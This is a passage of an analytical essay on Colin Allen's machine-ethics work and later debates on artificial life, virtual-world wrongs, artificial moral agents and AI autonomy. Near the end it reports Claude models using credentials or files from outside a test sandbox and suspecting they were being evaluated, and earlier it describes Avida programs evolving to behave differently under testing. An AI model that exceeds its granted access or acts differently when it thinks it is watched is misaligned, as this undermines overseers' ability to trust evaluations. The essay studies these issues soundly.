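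Thiel and colleagues compared such a maker with the God of the Book of Job and with Victor Frankenstein, who each face a creature's complaint about needless suffering. Theologians have often replied that a rich world with free creatures cannot exclude every evil. Thiel and colleagues suggested that artificial worlds might let researchers test this defence. They also saw a practical problem for laboratories. Under ethics rules, biologists should replace animals with models where they can, but a sufficiently complex model might itself deserve protection, and ethics committees would then have to review experiments on it.

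The theoretical biologist Claus Emmeche, whom Thiel and colleagues discuss, accepted that life need not be made of carbon, but replied that it needs some material basis and that a computer simulation is only a formal process. John Sullins, in *Ethics and Artificial Life* (2006), expected the dispute to move into the laboratory. He distinguished "dry" artificial life, which runs on computers, from "wet" artificial life, which uses biological material and which Allen's chapter leaves out. Sullins thought that successful wet experiments would provide strong evidence that life is a set of computable functions that any medium could carry out. But success with biological material would not show that silicon would also work.

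Even if artificial organisms were alive, that would not settle whether they have moral standing. Thiel and colleagues pointed out that nobody worries about the welfare of bacteria in a laboratory dish. They also considered the philosopher Andrew Brennan's argument that natural objects have moral standing because, unlike artefacts, they have no built-in function. The parasites that appeared in Tierra had no function either, since nobody had designed them. Yet it is hard to believe that anyone wrongs a program of 45 instructions by deleting it, so the lack of a function cannot be enough. If there is no compelling reason yet to give such creations moral standing, Thiel and colleagues recommended a "watching brief", with ethicists and researchers reviewing progress from time to time.

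Allen's second question, about boundaries, takes a distinctive form for evolved programs because nobody writes their behaviour directly. Keeping such programs inside a computer is fairly easy. Tierra's creatures, for example, ran on a simulated machine with its own instruction set, so the real computer could not run their code directly. Limiting their behaviour is harder, as the computer scientist Charles Ofria found with Avida, a later system of the same kind. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to respond to the test's distinctive inputs by not copying themselves. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, programs evolved that sped up only some of the time, and enough of them passed the test to persist.

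Ofria's test in Avida removed programs that copied themselves quickly during the test, so it favoured those that did so only outside it, though no program intended to deceive him. Anyone who limits an evolving system by testing and deleting will face the same pressure. For now this matters more than the creatures' welfare, since Stepney's 2025 overview still treats virtual life as a goal, as its title, *Towards Origins of Virtual Artificial Life*, indicates.

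### Wrongdoing in virtual worlds

The three questions in the abstract of Allen's chapter concern artificial life, robots and bots, but not virtual reality. The question about virtual reality that philosophers have discussed most is whether an act can be wrong if it harms nobody outside the virtual world.

In *The ethics of representation and action in Virtual Reality* (1999), Philip Brey considered both what users do in virtual worlds and how designers depict things in them. The ethical questions are easier when people share a virtual world. In 1993, a user of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual community, ran a program that made other people's characters appear to perform degrading sexual acts. The acts were fictional, but some of the people reading were deeply distressed.

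Brey examined two arguments about users who are alone with simulated characters. The argument from moral development, which resembles Kant's view of cruelty to animals, is that someone who practises cruelty on things that are not persons may become crueller to people. The argument from psychological harm is that members of a group can suffer from knowing that others enjoy acting out violence against it. The first argument depends on a causal claim that may be false. The second applies whatever the player goes on to do, but it would also condemn many harmless things that people find offensive, unless someone can say which kinds of offence count as harm.

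Brey's points about designers are stronger. A simulation can misrepresent the world or represent it in a way that is unfair to some group. If cars in a driving simulator stop in half the real distance, learners will take a false belief about stopping distances onto the road, whether or not anyone behaved badly in the simulator.

An exchange about violent games shows how hard the solitary case is. Matt McCormick argued in 2001 that neither the consequences of playing nor Kantian duties to others could explain why such games seem wrong. He thought Aristotle's ethics could, because a person who enjoys simulated cruelty is cultivating a bad character whether or not anyone else suffers. In *Locating the wrongness in ultra-violent video games* (2007), David Waddington worried that if simulated wrongs became very hard to distinguish from real ones, committing them for fun might devalue the idea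 of wrongness itself. A player can answer both writers by saying that enjoying a fiction, such as a crime novel, is not the same as approving of what happens in it. Waddington at least has a reply, since his argument concerns simulations so realistic that the difference between simulated and real wrongs is no longer obvious to the player.

Later experiments bear on the causal claim. Simone Kühn and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 77 adults to play either the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* or the non-violent *The Sims 3* daily for two months, or to play nothing. They found no meaningful increase in aggression among the *Grand Theft Auto V* players, either at the end of the two months or two months later. This counts against the argument from moral development as applied to ordinary games, although the participants were all adults and played on a screen.

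Immersive VR may have more lasting effects. Fernanda Herrera and colleagues (2018) had some participants experience losing their home in VR and others imagine it with the help of a written story. Over the next eight weeks, the two groups reported similar empathy for homeless people, but the VR group held more positive attitudes for longer, and more of them signed a petition supporting homeless people. In a second experiment, more participants signed after using VR than after reading the story or using a version on an ordinary computer screen.

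Signing a petition takes little effort, and eight weeks is a short time in the formation of someone's character. A change in sympathy for homeless people also doesn't show that virtual cruelty would make anyone cruel. But if a few minutes in a headset can shift attitudes for weeks in the direction the designers intended, designers cannot assume that other kinds of immersion have no lasting effect.

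## Objections and Allen's later views, 2010 to 2026

### The review of the handbook

Richard Spinello of Boston College reviewed Floridi's handbook for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* and gave Allen's chapter only part of one sentence. He wrote that Allen's and Wiegel's chapters lay out the debates about artificial moral agency and about whether particular uses of AI are proper. He objected to Floridi, who counted robots and bots as moral agents that are accountable but not responsible for what they do.

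Spinello answered that moral agency also requires free choice and some capacity to deliberate. Floridi wanted people to "censure" a bad artificial agent instead of punishing it, and Spinello asked what censuring a bot that collects someone's personal data could mean. If its programmers made it do that, they deserve the blame. If it is malfunctioning, indignation at the bot is as pointless as indignation at an earthquake. Spinello's two cases leave out a bot that learned to collect the data because doing so raised a score its makers had designed it to raise. That bot is not malfunctioning or following an instruction to collect data, but blaming it would still achieve nothing.

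Little of this applies to Allen. He later reposted a passage from *Moral Machines* in the online discussion of his essay *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011). In it, he and Wallach say that engineers should make machines act as much like moral agents as possible, whether or not they really are moral agents. They also answered the worry that calling machines moral agents lets people avoid responsibility. In their extreme example, someone who hires a contract killer cannot escape blame by saying that the killer should have applied his own ethical standards. If an employer remains responsible after hiring a full moral agent, someone who uses a machine with a few moral capacities should remain responsible too.

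The comparison works better when somebody ordered the harm than when nobody wanted it. The same passage predicts that companies might promote an independent legal status for their machines to limit their own liability. The Air Canada tribunal understood the airline's defence in much this way.

### Whether anyone should build artificial moral agents

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined six reasons that researchers had given for building such machines: that they are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that the public will not trust machines that aren't moral agents, that they would prevent immoral use, that they would reason better than people, and that building them would teach people about human morality. They found all six inadequate and argued that the development of commercial artificial moral agents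 should stop until someone offered better reasons.

Their reply on inevitability bears most directly on Allen, who had also treated autonomous systems as inevitable. They argue that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having to make the moral decision. For example, the program Corti advises a human on the risk that a caller is having a heart attack. A life may depend on its advice, but the human decides what to do. Similarly, nobody thinks a therapy dog in a care home has to be a "moral dog", even though its work matters morally.

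Eight researchers replied together in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), but they wrote separate answers on each reason and often disagreed. Fabio Fossa argued that whether a machine needs moral capacities depends on its task. If a person needs moral judgement to do a job, delegating the whole job to an autonomous machine means delegating the judgement too. Ben Byford added that people often cannot stay in charge, because some systems act too fast and passengers in self-driving cars stop paying attention.

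Adam Poulsen didn't think artificial moral agents were inevitable, but he wanted them in care work, where there are too few carers and good care depends on what each patient values. An elderly person may badly need company, and a robot that cannot take this into account may do harm even if it performs all its chores. He wanted to limit the robot's moral freedom to situations chosen beforehand and to give a surgical robot none, because an ethical decision in the middle of an operation could injure the patient. Susan and Michael Anderson would keep a person in the loop wherever people disagree about the ethics. Like Spinello, they also wanted a machine's designers and builders to be blamed for its bad behaviour.

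Fossa's argument seems right, but it starts from a decision to automate the job, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins can object to that decision. Byford gives a reason to automate some jobs, such as driving, but not the job of Corti's operator. So the critics' main point still holds, and anyone who wants to give a machine a moral role has to argue for it case by case. Alan Winfield, one of the eight, was close to agreeing with the critics. He valued artificial moral agents as a way to find out whether moral behaviour can be modelled at all, but was sceptical about using them in the real world.

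### Sentience and moral reasons

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) argued in *Moral zombies* that a machine without feelings cannot be a moral agent, however well it behaves. She adapted a thought experiment about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people and act like them but experience nothing. A moral zombie would give to charity or betray a friend without feeling empathy or guilt. She thought algorithms already resembled moral zombies in some tasks, such as deciding whom a company hires.

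Véliz argued, roughly, that a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, that something is a reason for an agent only if it matters to that agent, and that nothing matters to a being that feels nothing. Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. According to Véliz, the person's struggle is not a reason for the robot. The robot has no desires and does not know what aching arms feel like, so it is only carrying out an instruction. She also considered eight meanings that philosophers have given to "autonomy". She thought that acting without help, which is close to what engineers mean by the word, was irrelevant to moral agency, since a tornado also acts without help. In her view, only governing oneself and responding to reasons were relevant, and algorithms could do neither.

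The second step is the easiest to doubt. If a robot reliably changed what it did to spare people pain, even in situations its makers had not foreseen, some philosophers would say that pain was among its reasons. Véliz would say that the robot only behaved as if it had that reason, and that observing its behaviour could not settle the matter. She also wrote that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. That claim is less convincing now that people change what language models do by explaining things to them in ordinary sentences. She could still answer that a model responds to the words and not to what makes the reason good.

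Allen could accept much of this, since he never claimed that functional morality amounts to full moral agency. But he would resist making feeling the test of moral agency. In the 2011 discussion, he called the felt qualities of experience too contentious among philosophers to serve as a criterion.

But Véliz also claimed that no system without sentience will be able to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately, which Allen cannot accept. The philosopher James Moor had distinguished explicit ethical agents, which can identify ethical problems and work out what to do about them, from full ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Véliz held that the two categories are really one, because explicit ethical agents would need sentience too. Véliz's claim is partly a prediction about performance, and if it is true, functional morality will not get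 far. Aharoni's result, in which people rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of humans, counts somewhat against it. But the model was judging cases that somebody had already picked out as moral ones, and noticing a problem that nobody has mentioned may be harder.

### Allen in 2010 and 2011

In the November 2010 interview on unmanned systems, Allen described a moral decision as having several dimensions, including duties, consequences and trained dispositions. None of these always outranks the others, so any principle may have to give way in a particular case. He said that a robot carrying out an order must not disregard the interests of the people it isn't working for, but that a rule such as "never borrow a tool without asking" would be too rigid, because doing so is sometimes acceptable and may even be obligatory.

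Allen was more pessimistic than people who expected machine intelligence to take off within 25 to 30 years, but he said he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren were not surrounded by robots that could do anything a person can.

*The Future of Moral Machines* appeared in the *New York Times* online on Christmas Day 2011. It opens with Allen's doubts about the Singularity, the idea that machines will suddenly surpass human intelligence once computing power passes some threshold. People who expected it assumed that intelligence is basically computation, and he thought several sciences were moving away from that view towards one in which the body and surroundings matter as well. He still thought machine morality needed attention now, because the same research was producing better simulations of intelligent agents, which would increasingly control real machines.

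In the essay, Allen also raised a worry from the handbook chapter, asking whether talk of artificial moral agents might itself help to reduce human autonomy and lower the barriers to war. The passage appears in *Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes* (2012), a post on the blog he shared with Wallach.

Several philosophers replied on the National Humanities Center's website. Jonathan Dancy is known for moral particularism, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may not in another. He told Allen that following principles was the wrong goal, and that a machine needs to pick the appropriate response to each situation, as a wise person would. Allen agreed more than Dancy had expected. He treated "maximise overall well-being" as a rule of thumb, and said that no higher principle could settle every conflict between such rules. But he thought a rule-bound system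 might still achieve a lot, and compared the problem to the board game Go, at which the best programs then played like advanced amateurs. In 2016 a program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using a network that had learned which moves tend to win. Its subtle judgement came from learning, which gives Dancy some support, although programmers had supplied the rules of the game.

Mark Coeckelbergh thought that engineers should stop at operational morality, with devices such as speed limiters, and leave judgement to people. Allen asked why anyone expected companies to keep a person in the loop for machines with some moral sensitivity, when they did not do so for machines with almost none. It is fairly obvious who should supervise a car with a passenger, but not a driverless delivery van, and the market may drive out the more expensive supervised version. Allen was probably right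 about the commercial pressure, but a law could require a supervisor, and his argument is not a reason to oppose such a law.

Joanna Bryson objected that Allen had not asked whether people should treat machines as moral agents or as things they can wrong. She thought it unethical to build machines to which people would have obligations, and that some human should always be responsible for what a robot does. Allen replied that, within the five to ten years he was considering, no machine would warrant "the least qualms" about switching it off.

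### Delphi and the turn to wisdom

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, which has no connection with Colin Allen, put a system called Delphi online. Users typed in a situation and Delphi returned a moral verdict. Its makers had collected situations from sources such as novels, textbooks and advice columns, paid online workers to judge them, and trained a neural network on the results.

In the Carnegie Council article *Money can't buy you morality* (2022), Allen and his postdoctoral researcher Brett Karlan reported some of the verdicts. Spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were both okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. The first version classed violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children as wrong, because the workers disliked violence and the network could not distinguish harmless violence from harmful violence. Users also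 got it to produce racist and sexist statements, and within days the site had a disclaimer.

Allen and Karlan thought that anyone who remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within 24 hours because of its racist and sexist tweets, should have expected this. They also complained that Delphi's makers had dismissed ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic" and chosen a purely bottom-up design without mentioning two decades of arguments that neither approach is enough alone.

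The criticism of the public launch is fair, but Delphi was a more respectable experiment than the potato example suggests. It gave sensible answers about many situations it had not seen, and did better at this than general language models of the time. For example, it approved of helping a friend but not of helping a friend spread fake news. Its makers later described it as predicting the moral judgements of people in the United States, which is a more modest aim than telling users what is right. Silly answers from one network also don't show that learning from examples must fail. Later language models learn mostly from examples too, and they seldom make mistakes this crude.

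A month after the article, Kaspersen and Wallach interviewed Allen for a podcast episode, *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines?* He said that the criticism of *Moral Machines* that had affected him most came from Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology. She had asked why he and Wallach concentrated on autonomous machines at all, when people and machines work together and people usually set the machines' roles. Allen had acknowledged this kind of objection by the end of 2011, when he wrote of "well-designed systems of human-machine interaction", and by 2022 it had changed what he worked on.

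He had come to think that in these partnerships the machine stays "fundamentally dumb" and the person does the adapting. A friend had told him that a Google game, in which a program guessed what people were drawing, improved as she played. Allen pointed out that the program was not learning during the game. It showed players drawings it had recognised, and she had started to draw like them. He thought such unnoticed adjustment was a source of ethical problems, and with Karlan he began a project on wisdom, by which they meant understanding the limits of one's own knowledge. They wanted people to exercise this wisdom at every stage, from the first idea for a product to its use. Tesla drivers, for instance, might train in a simulator, as pilots do, on situations where the car's software is likely to fail, although Allen doubted that Tesla or its customers would want this.

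Allen also worried about people deferring to machines. A system that has given good advice may lead its users to trust advice they cannot assess. Explanations may not help much, because a bank's program could list the factors behind a loan decision and satisfy everyone while repeating an old bias. He suggested regularly confronting users with cases that show how little they understand the system. That seems more useful than a general warning, but a company would have to spend money to make its own product look less reliable.

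Allen's later work has turned to what language models can and cannot do. His list of talks shows that from 2023 he was asking how far these models narrow the gap to human intelligence. Cal Poly's *Appearance or Reality* (2024) announced a 2024 talk in which he asked whether AI needs emotions and distinguished detecting or imitating an emotion from having one. In a long video interview in August 2025, he again discussed top-down and bottom-up design, as well as whether AI could become more moral than people.

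Through all this he kept the hybrid design and the modest sense of "autonomy". Some philosophers disliked his use of the word because of its Kantian meaning, but he still defended it in 2022. He also remained more hopeful than Wallach that machines could one day be full moral agents. *Moral Machines* had focused mostly on improving the machine, but by 2022 he wanted to improve its designers and users too, partly because the systems of the time were weak. He said that GPT-3 rambled and contradicted itself when left to run. Models have since become far better at staying on task, which weakens that reason. But it makes his worry about deference more pressing, since people are more likely to defer to a machine that is usually right.

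### Ethical boundaries in 2026

In the handbook chapter, Allen asked whether people can make artificial agents respect ethical boundaries. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI fixes some firm boundaries, and within them the model is supposed to use judgement when its instructions don't cover a situation. The company dropped much of its detailed guidance on style and is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

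This is close to the hybrid that Allen had been recommending since 2000, except that his machine could revise its own principles, whereas OpenAI keeps control of the firm boundaries. As long as nobody can check a model's reasons for revising its principles, OpenAI's arrangement is safer.

A document of this kind states what a company wants, but it takes tests to find out what its models do. Anthropic tested several of its own models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with gaps that a model could exploit. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The scenarios offered unusual opportunities to do this, so the rate in ordinary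 work may well be lower.

Allen used the example of borrowing a tool without asking, and he wanted machines flexible enough to see when that is all right. A similar question arises when a model could use someone's password without asking. A flat prohibition looks better for passwords, because a wrong guess about permission could expose a whole company and the model can nearly always stop and ask.

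There is also some doubt about what the improvement means. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A low rate in a test the model can recognise is weaker evidence than the same rate in one it cannot, although nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves well because it suspects a test. Ofria's tests of Avida programs had a similar weakness.

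### Human freedom in 2026

In the chapter, Allen also asked how artificial agents may reduce human freedom or autonomy, and in November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued about this in public. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta supported keeping people in charge, and Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

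Amodei called the suggestion that he favours giving up human free will "absurd" and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is real. A passenger who lets a car drive has still chosen where to go, and so keeps their personal autonomy while the car gains machine autonomy. But the concern in the chapter was a gradual loss of freedom through dependence, which can happen without anyone deciding to let a machine govern. A city's banks might each delegate only loan approvals to a program, and its hospitals only the allocation of beds. If the staff then stopped questioning the results, as Allen feared in 2022, programs would in practice decide who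 could buy a house and who got treated first, and a voter who objected might find no official who could explain the decisions or felt able to overrule them.
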